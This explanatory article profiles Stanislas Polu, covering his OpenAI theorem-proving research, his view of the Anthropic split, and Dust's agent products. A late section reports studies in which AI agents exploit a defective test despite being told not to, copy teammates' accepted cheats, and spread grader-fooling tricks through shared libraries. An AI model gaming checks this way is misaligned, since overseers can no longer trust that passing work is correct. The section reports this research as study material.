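# Stanislas Polu's interviews on OpenAI, theorem proving, AI agents and the business of using frontier models

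## Who is Stanislas Polu, and what does he say about his years at OpenAI?

Stanislas Polu is a French software engineer and entrepreneur. He worked on mathematical reasoning at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from September 2019 to September 2022. He then founded Dust, a Paris company that sells other firms a platform for building AI agents, with Gabriel Hubert. The two had earlier founded a data analytics company that the payments firm Stripe bought in the mid-2010s, and Polu stayed at Stripe for about five years. He has therefore worked in the AI industry both as a researcher at a lab that trains models and as a customer of such labs.

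A large language model, or model for short, is a neural network that has learned to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and use tools. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and large laboratories usually sell them. Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Sellers charge for it by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. An agent is a model with instructions and tools that carries out a task in several steps, such as collecting a week of messages about outages and turning them into a table.

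### The interviews

Five conversations between 2024 and 2026 cover most of the ground, and several of the hosts had money or friendship in the matter.

- Early 2024: Madrona's *Dust Founders Bet Foundation Models Will Change How Companies Work*. Jon Turow, a partner at the venture capital firm Madrona, spoke to Polu and Hubert together. Dust had won a place on IA40, a list of AI startups that Madrona promotes.
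- November 2024: Sequoia Capital's *Dust’s Gabriel Hubert and Stanislas Polu*, an episode of the podcast Training Data, again with both founders. The hosts, Konstantine Buhler and Pat Grady, work for an investor in Dust. Sequoia Capital dates the partnership to 2023 and lists Buhler as the partner responsible.
- November 2024: Latent Space's *Agents @ Work*, with Polu alone. The hosts were Alessio Fanelli, a partner at the venture firm Decibel, and Swyx, the founder of Smol.ai. Swyx also held shares in Temporal, a software supplier that Dust pays.
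- June 2026: MLOps Community's *Agents & the $40M Bet on Multiplayer AI* (2026), with Polu alone. The host, Demetrios Brinkmann, runs interviews for a community of machine-learning engineers and ended this one by recommending Dust's events.
- 2026: French Tech Journal's *Your Next Coworker Won’t Be Human. Dust Thinks That’s Just the Beginning*, a journalist's write-up of a talk at the VivaTech fair, with selected quotations.

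Polu's interviewers didn't challenge him very hard. Buhler, their investor, told the founders that their predictions had been "consistently prescient", though Grady did press Polu for a definite answer when he hedged.

The transcripts also need some care. Software produced at least part of them, as Madrona states, and some names are wrong. In the Latent Space transcript, Greg Brockman becomes "Greg Buckman", the Anthropic split becomes "entropic splits", and several of Polu's answers are attributed to a man who was not present. In the MLOps Community transcript, Dust appears once as "DUSK". Readers can correct a misspelt name, but a wrong speaker label is worse, especially in the joint interviews, where a remark of Hubert's could be attributed to Polu.

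### The way to OpenAI

Polu studied at the École Polytechnique and Stanford, and worked at Oracle. He says he made "a gazillion mistakes" at his first company before Stripe bought it, in 2015 according to Madrona. Near the end of his time at Stripe he moved back to Paris, nine hours away from his team, which left him free to explore other fields. He told Latent Space that he considered self-driving vehicles, then computer security, then mathematics, in decreasing order of their likely effect on the world.

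He and some friends tried to make radio-controlled cars drive themselves, and he nearly founded a self-driving truck company. He decided against it because the business looked too operational, the team wasn't right, and he didn't want to find out one day that a bug of his had killed a family. In security, he tried fuzzing, which means feeding software endless mutated inputs until something breaks. He and a friend used a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to produce the mutations, and rewarded it for inputs that got further into the program. The idea didn't work out because ordinary evolutionary algorithms were much faster.

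That left mathematics. He had started on SAT solving, which means checking whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, when OpenAI was setting up a reasoning team. He knew Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, from Stripe, and reached Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, through him. The hosts remarked that the search took two months, from July to September 2019. Polu admitted, with apologies to Stripe's founders, that he had begun it while still working for them.

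Polu had no doctorate and had never done research. Sutskever wanted to try working with him anyway, Polu thinks because Brockman had vouched for his engineering. Polu flew to San Francisco, passed the interviews and got an offer. Then Bob McGrew of OpenAI called to ask when he was coming, and Polu replied that he was staying in Paris. Polu says the offer vanished on the spot, though he admitted at once that it "wasn't as hard as that". After more talks OpenAI took him on as a contractor, but he says he felt like an employee in practice.

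### Compute as a management tool

Polu worked only on mathematics at OpenAI, mostly on proofs that a computer can check. His explanation of how he could keep doing this for three years is the most informative thing he says about the company, because it describes how a laboratory steers people it cannot easily supervise.

Polu told Latent Space that OpenAI always set aside a large part of its computing power for the GPT series. Before Anthropic's founders left, most of it went to a project called Nest, which was essentially GPT-3. Smaller teams further from the core explored specific problems or worked on algorithms. Researchers on those teams could pick any topic, but they did not get chips for experiments that did not fit OpenAI's mission. Allocating chips this way let managers show researchers the priorities when they could not very well give them orders.

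A researcher started a project by requesting computing time, and had to show progress a few weeks later. Progress could be a positive result or convincing evidence that an approach fails, which Polu considers often harder to get and more interesting. As colleagues became excited about the project, its allocation grew. At some point the allocation peaked and fell back "mostly to zero", and the researcher began again in another direction. Polu compared the process to reinforcement learning, the training method in which a system does more of whatever earned it a reward.

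Fanelli cited a blog post in which Polu counted over 10,000 fine-tuned models and 10 million hours on A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips at the time. That is roughly 1,100 chips running continuously for a year, for work outside the company's main project.

This account comes only from Polu, who acknowledges that his was a favourable case. He says the process was imperfect, that mathematics had a head start because people assumed it fitted the mission, and that riskier subjects had a harder time. A researcher who never secured much of an allocation would probably say less about the freedom to choose a topic. In effect, researchers could choose a topic but had to apply for the budget to pursue it.

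### Sutskever and Altman

The reasoning team had its own manager, but Sutskever advised it closely and, in the first years, coached Polu directly. Polu was surprised by how much time Sutskever spent going from team to team, explaining where OpenAI was heading and trying to pull the groups towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The plan was to reach it through scale, on the view that the transformer was general enough to learn anything and the rest was a matter of computing power.

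Swyx asked whether this belief came from the scaling-law paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which measured how predictably language models improve as their size, data and computing power grow. Polu thought it was older. That is possible, though the margin is narrow: he arrived in September 2019, and the paper appeared in January 2020. Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research and now runs Anthropic, gives stronger support for Polu's account. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalls Sutskever telling him around 2016 or 2017 that "the models just want to learn".

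Polu describes Sutskever as the one who showed everybody the direction, but Amodei says that he and Sutskever probably set it together, and that he and his own collaborators drove it from 2018 to 2020. Both men may be right about what they saw, since Polu saw most of Sutskever, who advised his team.

He told Sequoia Capital that Sutskever was "a genius leader" rather than a genius builder. He named two other OpenAI researchers, Szymon [Sidor] and Jakub [Pachocki], as examples of "pure genius".

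Sam Altman had become chief executive not long before Polu arrived, and at first he struck Polu as a very high-level manager. By Polu's second year, Altman could discuss the mathematics project knowledgeably over lunch, despite having no training in machine learning. Polu says a leader can do without the technical details if he knows the goal, the current work and the latest results. He admires this ability to move between overview and detail but had little need for it himself, since his first company reached ten people and Dust had 25 in late 2024.

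When Brinkmann asked Polu in 2026 what he had carried over into Dust, he answered "mostly Stripe over OpenAI". Polu joined Stripe when it had about 150 people, and he is fondest of the period before it reached 500, when it ran well with hardly any management. His theory, which he also calls "slightly bullshit", is that Stripe worked like a simulated flock of birds, where each bird follows simple rules. It keeps a little apart from its neighbours, moves towards birds that are far away, and flies in the same direction as the others. At Stripe, he says, trust kept people from looking over each other's shoulders, open mailing lists brought together people who were unknowingly working on the same thing, and the goal was easy to grasp. He had used the same image in 2024 for Sutskever, who tried to "flock the different teams together".

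### The split that produced Anthropic

Around the end of 2020, Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and later founded Anthropic. The departure surprised Polu because GPT-3 had just been a success. He told Latent Space that he "wasn't in the weeds" of it. As he understood it, people disagreed about commercialization, especially the API, the interface through which outside developers pay to use a model. He did not know whether that was the core of the dispute. Safety and a simple wish to start a company also came up as possible causes, but he could not say whether either was. (The transcript breaks this exchange into short fragments, and its speaker labels are unreliable here.) OpenAI recovered faster than he expected, he thinks because it was still mostly a research organisation with a clear mission and still had its computing power.

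Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it is false that his group left OpenAI because of its deal with Microsoft or because they disliked commercialization. They had built GPT-3, and he had helped commercialize it. He was concerned with how to bring very powerful AI into the world cautiously and honestly, with safety as more than a recruiting phrase. In a Bloomberg interview reported by Business Today (2026), he asked more bluntly why anyone should argue with people when "you don't trust them".

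These versions are closer than they look, because a colleague two teams away can easily mistake a quarrel about how to sell a technology for one about whether to sell it. Amodei knows his own motives far better than Polu does, but he also runs OpenAI's rival and has a strong incentive to describe his exit as a matter of principle. Polu has less at stake, since Dust buys models from both companies, but he also knows much less about the split. Amodei's account should count for more on what caused the split, and Polu's on how the researchers who stayed reacted to it.

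### Why he left

Polu calls his time at OpenAI the PhD he had always wanted. He also found research hard. He said a researcher digs for weeks, finds something, is excited for 12 seconds, and in the 13th realises it was obvious. He had never particularly wanted a research career, and he had begun to doubt that the technology of the time would produce an artificial mathematician.

He told Sequoia Capital that the trigger was playing with GPT-4, which he found "crazy useful" and which almost nobody outside OpenAI knew existed. Secrecy was only part of the problem, because OpenAI's revenue was "ridiculously small" even though GPT-3.5 was already available through the API. He describes GPT-3.5 as a slightly smaller version of GPT-4 and considers it to have been much better than ChatGPT. He concluded that the models were good enough and that products were missing.

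Polu's other motive for leaving was the possibility that AGI was coming soon. If it was, this was "the last train leaving the station to start a company", since machines would do everything afterwards. Polu calls the two motives contradictory, because he was leaving partly because he expected his own research to move slowly and partly because the technology might reach AGI. But both were reasons to start a company. If progress slowed, there would be years of product work to do on existing models, and if it didn't, a founder had to hurry. He still saw room for new companies in June 2026, when he told MLOps Community that there were "many, many, many opportunities" left to build.

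His dates for GPT-4 roughly match OpenAI's. He told Latent Space that by September 2022 the model had been ready internally for a few months. He told Sequoia Capital, probably in the late summer of 2024, that its training had ended slightly over two years earlier. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the safety document released with the model in March 2023, dates the end of training to August 2022. That fits his second statement, but "a few months" is too long unless he was counting unfinished versions that staff could already try. Either way, he could have used GPT-4 before he left, about half a year before the public got it.

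## Why did he work on theorem proving, and have his views on reasoning held up?

Polu's research at OpenAI combined language models with formal proof systems. These are programs, such as Lean and Metamath, in which people write a proof as code and the computer checks every step. Language models are creative but make mistakes, he told Latent Space. Formal proof systems let no faulty step through but produce few ideas. Polu wanted the model to supply the ideas and the proof system to reject the bad ones.

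Theorem proving attracted Polu mainly as a way to train models. A model can improve by practice only if something can tell its good attempts from its bad ones, and with ordinary text that usually means paying people to read them. Polu told Sequoia Capital that formal mathematics removes this limit because it offers "perfect verification". Guillaume Lample, who later co-founded the French AI company Mistral, was pursuing the same idea at Facebook's research lab. Gabriel Hubert, Polu's co-founder at Dust, remembers the pitch as being that maths would lead to software, and software to the rest.

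In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) compared theorem proving to the board game Go. In both, a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, and it can produce new training data without human help. DeepMind's AlphaZero had already mastered Go by playing against itself. Polu and Sutskever also thought that proving theorems "very likely" requires general reasoning, and that progress in mathematics would therefore carry over to other subjects. None of Polu's three main papers tested that assumption, though a lot depends on it.

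### How a proof search works

One example is the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means twice some whole number. The search starts with the single goal of showing that *a + b* is even, given that *a* and *b* are even.

1. The model reads the goal and writes several tactics. A tactic is a command that proves the current goal or turns it into simpler ones. One of these tactics cites a theorem that doesn't exist, so the proof system rejects it. Another unpacks the definition, so that *a = 2m* and *b = 2n*. The proof system applies it, and the new goal is to find a whole number *k* with *2m + 2n = 2k*.
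2. The model has to come up with *k*. It suggests *mn* and *m + n*. Both are whole numbers, so the proof system accepts both and returns two possible goals: *2m + 2n = 2mn* and *2m + 2n = 2(m + n)*.
3. The search program keeps all open goals in a queue and takes the most promising one, here the goal with *m + n*.
4. The model suggests `ring`, a Lean tactic for routine algebra. That proves the goal and completes the proof.
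5. Each goal on the successful path, together with its tactic, becomes a training example. The goal with *mn* is false in general, so it stays unproved and serves as an example of a goal to avoid. The retrained model then starts the next round.

Choosing *k* is the hard part for a conventional program, because the goal doesn't specify it. Polu and Sutskever suspected that older provers fell short of people mainly in inventing such terms. Their example is the proof that 3 + 2 = 5, where the prover has to produce 4 + 1 as an intermediate term.

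### Three papers, 2020 to 2022

GPT-f, the prover in the 2020 paper, worked in Metamath, whose main library held about 38,000 proofs. The model generated 32 tactics for each goal, and a standard search worked through 128 goals. At first the program ranked goals by the probability the model had assigned to the tactics leading to them. Later it ranked them by the model's estimate of whether they could be proved.

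GPT-f proved 56.22% of the theorems that Polu and Sutskever had held back for testing, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system. The Metamath community also accepted 23 of its proofs because they were shorter than the existing ones. Pre-training improved the model more than the retraining loop did. On a separate set of validation theorems, a model first trained on web text, code and mathematical writing scored 42.56%, while the same model without that training scored 31.58%. Two rounds of retraining then added less than five percentage points.

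Theorems from one system's library are poorly suited to comparing systems, so Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, collected 488 problems written in formal language. Forty come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school pupils, and 120 from the AMC and AIME, two American contests. MATH, an existing collection of contest problems in English, supplied 260, and the rest are custom problems.

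Polu seems to have mixed up MATH and miniF2F on Latent Space, where he described MATH as running from AMC problems up to "some IMO problems". *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) lists the AMC 10, the AMC 12, the AIME "and more" as sources, and puts AIME problems at the highest of five difficulty levels. It mentions the IMO when describing a three-time gold medallist who tried 20 of the problems. Polu's description fits miniF2F, which takes more than half its problems from MATH.

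With eight attempts per problem, GPT-f solved 1.6% of the miniF2F test problems in Metamath and 29.2% in Lean. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to Lean's tactics, which complete far more of a proof in each step. A search that tried a fixed list of Lean tactics, with no neural network, solved 18.0%. Much of the early success therefore came from the tactics, even though the neural network was supposed to supply the inventive steps.

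They also compared GPT-f in Lean with GPT-3, a larger model, answering MATH problems in English. GPT-f solved 51.4% of the algebra problems and GPT-3 solved 6.0%. The comparison favours GPT-f because GPT-3 had to find the answer, while a formal statement usually contains the answer, so GPT-f usually only had to prove it. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) also found discrepancies between the formal and English versions of more than half the problems in miniF2F, the benchmark used for GPT-f.

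A Go program that plays itself always has an opponent of about the right strength, but a theorem prover has only a list of statements to prove. If they are all too hard, it never finds a proof to learn from. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem by giving the model thousands of statements of varied difficulty, without proofs. The model could prove the easy ones, train on those proofs, and return to the harder ones.

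They tested this on 5,600 computer-generated inequalities. The full loop proved six of the 800 statements at the hardest level. That is very few, but extra searching without retraining proved none.

The gains on competition problems were small. The final model solved 36.6% of the miniF2F test problems with 64 attempts each, a record at the time, but the starting model had already solved 33.6% with the same number of attempts. A full run took the equivalent of about 2,000 days of computing on a single A100 chip. The solved problems included two adapted from the IMO, one of them much weaker than the original. Polu and colleagues wrote that their models could not chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning.

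They also identified a shortage of suitable statements as what was holding the method back. The loop might keep improving as long as it had them, but someone would have to produce far more. They had translated 327 exercises by hand, and suggested that machines might one day translate ordinary mathematics into formal language.

### DeepMind's silver medal

Two years later DeepMind did this on a huge scale. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), two of the company's systems together scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 IMO problems, one point short of gold. AlphaProof, which works in Lean, solved three problems, and a specialised geometry system solved a fourth.

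Polu called the result "mind blowing" on Latent Space. He and Lample had been aiming at the IMO, and a medal had seemed remote. He also thought there was "nothing too magical" in the approach, which he described as reinforcement learning plus much more data from autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into formal statements. DeepMind had not yet published its method, so he was relying partly on a recent talk by David Silver, a researcher there.

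A year later, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gave the details and largely confirmed his account of the training. (Thomas Hubert, the first author, is not Polu's co-founder.) A version of Google's Gemini model turned about one million problems into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then trained on these statements for about 80,000 chip-days on Google's TPUs, 40 times the figure for Polu's 2022 run, although the chips differ too much for an exact comparison.

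Automatic translation into formal statements makes many mistakes. DeepMind's AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement, so even a bad translation gave it a valid exercise.

Polu's summary leaves out how AlphaProof solved the contest problems. For each hard problem, it generated many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those before returning to the original. Each of its three solutions took two to three days of this training. Google DeepMind had mentioned the technique in its 2024 announcement, so Polu could have known about it. The technique makes a large difference. On past IMO problems, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours of ordinary search per problem, and 58.3% with 500 TPU-days of this extra training.

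This is still reinforcement learning with a lot of computing power, so "nothing too magical" is defensible, but it is more than a larger copy of the 2022 loop. Experts also translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof eventually solved 99.6% of the test problems in a corrected version of miniF2F.

### Two futures

Polu was much less sure about reasoning in general. He described two possible futures to Sequoia Capital. In one, models keep improving, mostly through scale, and a few large labs compete to build ever bigger ones. In the other, models stop becoming much more capable, everyone else catches up, and a few years later people train a "GPT6" on a laptop in hours.

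Pat Grady, one of the hosts, asked which future he expected. Polu called the question tricky but leaned towards the plateau. In his view, reasoning, "the one core thing that matters for changing the world", had been "pretty flat" since GPT-4 finished training about two years before, though he gave no measurements. Grady cited the view of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that progress is exponential and only looks flat because new models appear so rarely. Polu replied that progress had still been slower than his most optimistic expectations.

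He had forecast a major reasoning breakthrough for 2024, but conceded that it "hasn't come, for sure". He said the cause might be practical, since the next generation of models needed enormous clusters of chips, and in clusters that large, some chips are failing nearly all the time.

The founders almost certainly recorded this conversation before OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 12 September 2024. Sequoia's page gives no recording date, but Polu refers to the "next four months" as the time left for another of his 2024 forecasts, which points to late August or early September. Neither founder mentions o1 when discussing reasoning breakthroughs, though it would have been the obvious example.

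According to the summary on the same page, however, both men thought o1 was an incremental advance, not a major breakthrough. Someone may have added this after asking them, but it doesn't fit the conversation and is weak evidence of what Polu thought.

If o1 counts as the breakthrough, his forecast came true within weeks of his giving up on it. There is a good case that it does, because Hubert and colleagues credit o1 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with showing that language models reason better as developers scale up reinforcement learning.

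Polu had looked to cluster size to explain the delay. His remarks on mathematics in the same interview proved more accurate. He said that having a verifier "should unlock something" at some point, and training on answers that a computer can check became central to the new reasoning models.

### Was the formal part necessary?

For many problems, though, the verifier can be simpler than a formal proof system. It can compare the final answer with a known one, or run a program and see whether it passes its tests. Hendrycks and colleagues had pointed out in 2021 that a computer could grade their benchmark without a "cumbersome theorem proving environment". They were thinking of testing models, but the method also works for training them. It is a weaker check than Lean's, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, but it takes far less work and nobody has to translate the problem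 into Lean.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 on that year's Olympiad problems, achieved without Lean. Their models wrote proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, and people graded them. Google DeepMind had already tried a natural-language system on the 2024 problems alongside AlphaProof. Hubert and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the Olympiad was still out of reach for language models, but this was already out of date. The medals are the best evidence against Polu's particular bet, because they showed that models didn't need a formal checker at the contest he had been aiming at.

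Formal proof matters more in research, where nobody has an answer key and a referee may need months to read a proof. Hubert and colleagues argue that people can trust AlphaProof's output even where no human proof exists to compare it with, because Lean checks every step. They concede that AlphaProof has succeeded mainly at contest problems, which draw on a fixed library of concepts, whereas research mathematicians have to add new ones.

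AlphaProof is still very close to the division of labour Polu described, with a model that comes up with ideas and a checker that rejects any mistakes. It also learned from the checker's results, as he had hoped. Formal mathematics was therefore useful for training, but it was not the only way to reach a medal.

The Olympiad results also count against Polu's doubt about an artificial mathematician, which was part of why he left OpenAI. He told Sequoia Capital that he had seen "a very long slow path forward". DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal level less than two years after he left, although winning a contest medal is not the same as being a mathematician. The models of 2022 had not had the reinforcement learning that later made models good at reasoning, so "current technology" might not include it. But his own paper from that year described repeatedly training a language model on its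 own verified proofs, and named automatic translation as a way to scale this up. He had much of the right method but underestimated how soon it would get results.

His view of the plateau has changed since. In June 2026 he told MLOps Community that models "seem to be getting better consistently", though he still called it an open question whether this would last. He also found them uneven, superhuman at one task and hopeless at a slightly different one. He remains certain that a plateau will come, because energy and other resources are limited, but he thinks it might take one year, five, 20 or 100, and that machines might be superintelligent by then. That range makes the forecast nearly impossible to test, and the claim is much weaker than his suggestion in 2024 that progress in reasoning might already have stalled.

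## What does he say works when companies use AI agents?

Dust's current product is its third. The company started in 2022 with a tool for developers building on language models. Polu had concluded from his research that a chain of model calls designed around a single example will fail on others, so Dust let developers run a dozen examples at once and inspect every step on screen. He told Latent Space that LangChain, an open-source toolkit for the same developers, "just beat the shit out of us". In early 2023 Dust tried XP1, a browser extension that could summarise a newspaper article or extract the data from a LinkedIn page. It then built its current platform, where employees who can't program create agents that use their company's data.

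XP1 ran on a small model, which frustrated Polu because he had already used GPT-4. He designed the extension around what the small model could do and counted on better, faster and cheaper models to improve it later. But in June 2026 he told MLOps Community that whenever Dust predicted in detail what it could build in a year, the models changed and the prediction turned out completely wrong. He now gives his staff a direction for about six months and expects to revise it after three.

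### Short scripts in English

Building for the models available in 2024 meant keeping agents simple. AutoGPT, an open-source program, takes a broad goal and lets the model choose every step towards it. Polu found the idea exciting but said that with the models of the time such an agent "just gets lost".

Dust's users wrote out the steps instead: take this page, run that search, fetch that document, and return the result in this format. Polu called it programming in English. The instructions named the tools, so the model had few decisions to make, and it could carry information between two programs that weren't designed to work together. Models went wrong when users gave them 16 tools and a vague goal. One wrong detail in a tool call could spoil everything that followed.

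His example was Dust's own weekly meeting, which needed a table of the week's outages and product releases. Staff had already posted these on Slack, so one agent read the week's messages and made the table. Other agents drew graphs of revenue and progress. Polu planned to add more agents until they covered the whole meeting, then add one that would run the others and produce a finished page. He estimated this would save an hour of company time at every meeting.

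He thought a hierarchy of this kind, built from pieces that already worked, could achieve almost as much as AutoGPT was meant to. But Dust had not yet tried agents that call other agents. Polu also had a commercial reason to start small, because an operations team at an ordinary software company understands an agent that makes a table but would be baffled if asked to build AutoGPT.

### Data connections, feedback and screens

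Polu said in 2024 that Dust's main limit was how easily users could connect their data, and that the quality of the models mattered less. Even the best model can't make the outage table without access to the Slack channel.

Besides access, an agent needs data in a form it can use. In Notion, a program for shared documents, some user-created databases hold figures and others hold long passages of text, and an agent has to treat them differently. Airbyte, a service that copies data between programs, delivers a Notion page as a mass of structured blocks, which Polu found of little use to a model. Salesforce, where sales teams keep customer records, was harder still because every company arranges it differently. Dust didn't support it directly at the time, and Polu expected customers would have to supply the database queries themselves. He had found no approach that worked well except having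 Dust build and maintain each connection.

Polu gave formal evaluations, systematic tests of how well an agent performs, a low priority. Choosing between two versions of GPT-4 might improve results by 5%, he said, while work on the product could give 80%. Real conversations are also hard to score, because even a person reading the record often can't tell whether the user left satisfied or gave up. So Dust asked users for feedback, which an agent's builder could use to improve the agent's instructions. Polu conceded that evaluations would be necessary eventually, "because we still want to be serious people".

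That was a sensible order for a company of 25 people, but users can only report the mistakes they notice, and a wrong revenue figure in a tidy graph may go unreported. Dust seems to have kept the preference. At a December 2025 conference, described in Scaleway's *Insights from ai-PULSE 2025*, Pauline Pham of Dust favoured letting teams inspect each of an agent's actions rather than testing agents on fixed benchmarks.

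Polu strongly preferred that agents operate other software through APIs, which let programs exchange data and commands directly. Most of Dust's connections work this way. An agent can also look at the screen and click like a person, but Polu said he would hit his computer if the future meant watching that. Most of the software his customers used had an API, and he expected software without one to become rarer. He was more interested in agents that act on public websites, many of which have no API, and hoped someone would find a way to turn a cluttered page into a short list of possible actions.

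Adept, which other former OpenAI staff founded at about the same time as Dust, took the opposite approach. It was training its own model to use software, and wanted a simulated environment in which agents could practise. Polu said Dust did no research and trained no models. It also worked with live company systems, where an agent can't practise by failing repeatedly, as a theorem prover can, because its mistakes could include refunding real customers in error. Amazon had hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and part of his team a few months before the interview. That may have had more to do with the cost of training models than with how well agents can work by clicking on screens.

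Companies have since started using agents that operate a screen. At the December 2025 conference, Aurélien Delfosse of H company, which builds them, described agents that test software and operate old programs. Scaleway reports that they combine one model that locates things on the screen, one that plans the actions and one that criticises them. Polu had expected such agents to remain useful for old programs, so he was largely right about companies, although agents' screen-based work hasn't disappeared. The description comes from a seller and includes no success rates.

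### Longer runs by 2026

Anthropic's *Dust aide les entreprises à créer des agents basés sur l'IA exploitables*, a page that presents Dust as a satisfied customer, has the best figures on how Dust's agents have changed. Dust used to allow three tool calls per run by default and eight at most. Agents kept hitting the limit and returning truncated results, so Dust raised it to 24. Runs that used to take four or five steps now take eight or more, and an agent doing research consults 14 sources instead of five. Some research runs last over ten minutes and use the hierarchy that Polu had only sketched in 2024, in which one agent directs others that search the web, internal documents and company databases.

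Anthropic credits its own models for this but publishes no error rates, and an agent can take more steps without getting better answers. But Polu's advice has moved in the same direction. In the MLOps Community interview, he agreed with Brinkmann that people now hand agents a whole problem instead of setting up each step.

He has also changed his mind about search. Early models could process only a little text at once, so developers used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program cuts documents into pieces, finds those that seem relevant to a question and gives them to the model. Polu now calls this a "weird moment". He argues that the best method is to give models the search tools people use, even though this takes longer, because models learn from human text and behaviour and can now process much more text at once.

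Dust still uses RAG, however. Anthropic describes a retrieval pipeline connected to more than 100 data sources. Dust's agents can also reach many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to software, so Dust doesn't need to build each of those connections separately. That weakens Polu's 2024 case for building every connection himself. But MCP doesn't determine which information an agent needs for a given job, and Polu still considered that an open question in 2026.

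### Why a week of work needs a pod

Polu says most people still use AI in "single-player mode", working alone with an agent and sharing only the result. This is partly because agents are erratic and their working sessions are messy, and partly because the tasks are short. In June 2026 he said agents could handle tasks of up to a couple of hours, or perhaps half a day, mostly in programming. He was citing METR, a nonprofit that measures a task by how long a skilled person would need for it, so an agent may finish a half-day task much faster. His figure is already too low, since by December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

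He argues that one person will no longer be able to steer agents once they can do a week's work. Few programming jobs last a week without involving a designer, a product manager or someone who looks after the servers, and long jobs outside programming involve even more teams. He told French Tech Journal that the bottleneck then "shifts from generation to coordination".

Dust's answer is the pod, a shared workspace for a group of people and agents. Polu explained it with the 2026 version of the weekly meeting, which takes place on a Tuesday:

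1. On Monday morning someone starts an agent that has instructions for the meeting. The agent creates a pod, with a separate session for each slide and for the person responsible for it.
2. It collects the latest figures on revenue and customers, the product work from GitHub, where the programmers keep their code, and the state of customer support. From these it drafts the slides.
3. It messages each person, asks what they want to highlight, and works on the slide with them.
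4. Each session has its own files. When a slide is ready, the agent moves it to the pod's shared folder, where everyone can see and change it.
5. Around noon on Tuesday the agent runs again and reminds anyone who hasn't finished. Two hours before the meeting it combines the slides into one presentation.

In 2024 Polu imagined a page that would appear without anyone asking for it. The 2026 version does more of the work but also involves more people. An agent could in theory delete everything in the shared folder. Polu said the storage keeps old versions, but in June users couldn't go back through them.

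His argument for pods is incomplete. A week-long job needs several people partly because no single person has all the skills, and a capable agent might have them. It would still lack the authority to decide what matters and any knowledge nobody has written down, which is roughly what the agent asks for in step 3. So the weekly meeting is a good example of why people stay involved, but it is weak evidence about week-long tasks, because much of the two days is spent waiting for replies.

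### Agents that review one another

Polu has also worked on groups of agents with much less human involvement. His open-source system srchd lets agents publish findings, review them and cite one another, much as researchers do. On 6 November 2025, he gave a talk called "The Outer-Loop Era" at dotAI, an AI conference in Paris.

The talk inspired an outside user to build a similar system, which Jupi's *I used a network of collaborative agents* describes. The agents cannot message one another. A program repeatedly runs each agent through the same cycle, showing it which of its papers the others have accepted and which reviews it owes. Reviewers grade papers on a four-point scale, and an agent can't submit anything new until it finishes its reviews. Agents can name a paper as the best solution so far, with reasons, and can edit their own standing instructions, which they mostly use for notes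 and to-do lists.

The group solved a mathematical puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street. Jupi credits peer review with filtering out wrong approaches, but doesn't report how a single agent would have done with the same computing time, so the benefit of using a group is unproven. The reviewers are also models, so a faulty step can get through if they make the same mistake. In Polu's theorem-proving work, the proof system would have rejected that step.

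Agents that read one another's work can also pick up bad habits. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments, none involving Dust, that tested how often agents would cheat to pass an automatic check. The experiments used six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), the tasks were programming exercises with a defective test, which the agents had instructions not to exploit and could report instead.

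Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Newsroom America reports that 4% of agents that saw only honest work cheated. Rejecting the cheat was a poor defence, since 34% of agents still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject it. The habit carried over to a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

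This is a more serious problem for srchd than for the weekly meeting, where a person who knows the subject looks at the slides and there is no automatic test to fool. In srchd the agents judge one another, and Vaid's results suggest that a bad review offers little protection once other agents have seen the cheat. tbreak reports a similar outcome in a Google DeepMind study of research agents, where a way of fooling the grader spread through a shared library. About 24% of the agents objected but had no way to stop it.

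The choice of model matters a great deal. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was shown an accepted cheat in 84 trials and identified the faulty test every time. Dust's customers choose a model for each agent, so two agents in the same pod could differ widely in how readily they copy a cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in code and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on it 200 times. The agent neither copied nor removed the cheat. Mawer blames the rules for accepting work rather than the code that agents can see, but he tested only Claude Code, so the result may owe as much to the model.

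### Who stays in charge

Early in 2024 Polu told Madrona that people keep the "agency" when they use AI assistants, but hand it over when they delegate to interns. A manager gives an intern a whole task, so it has to be one the intern can do. With AI assistants, the skilled person stays in control and uses them for parts of the work. Polu thought ten assistants might therefore help someone far more than ten interns would.

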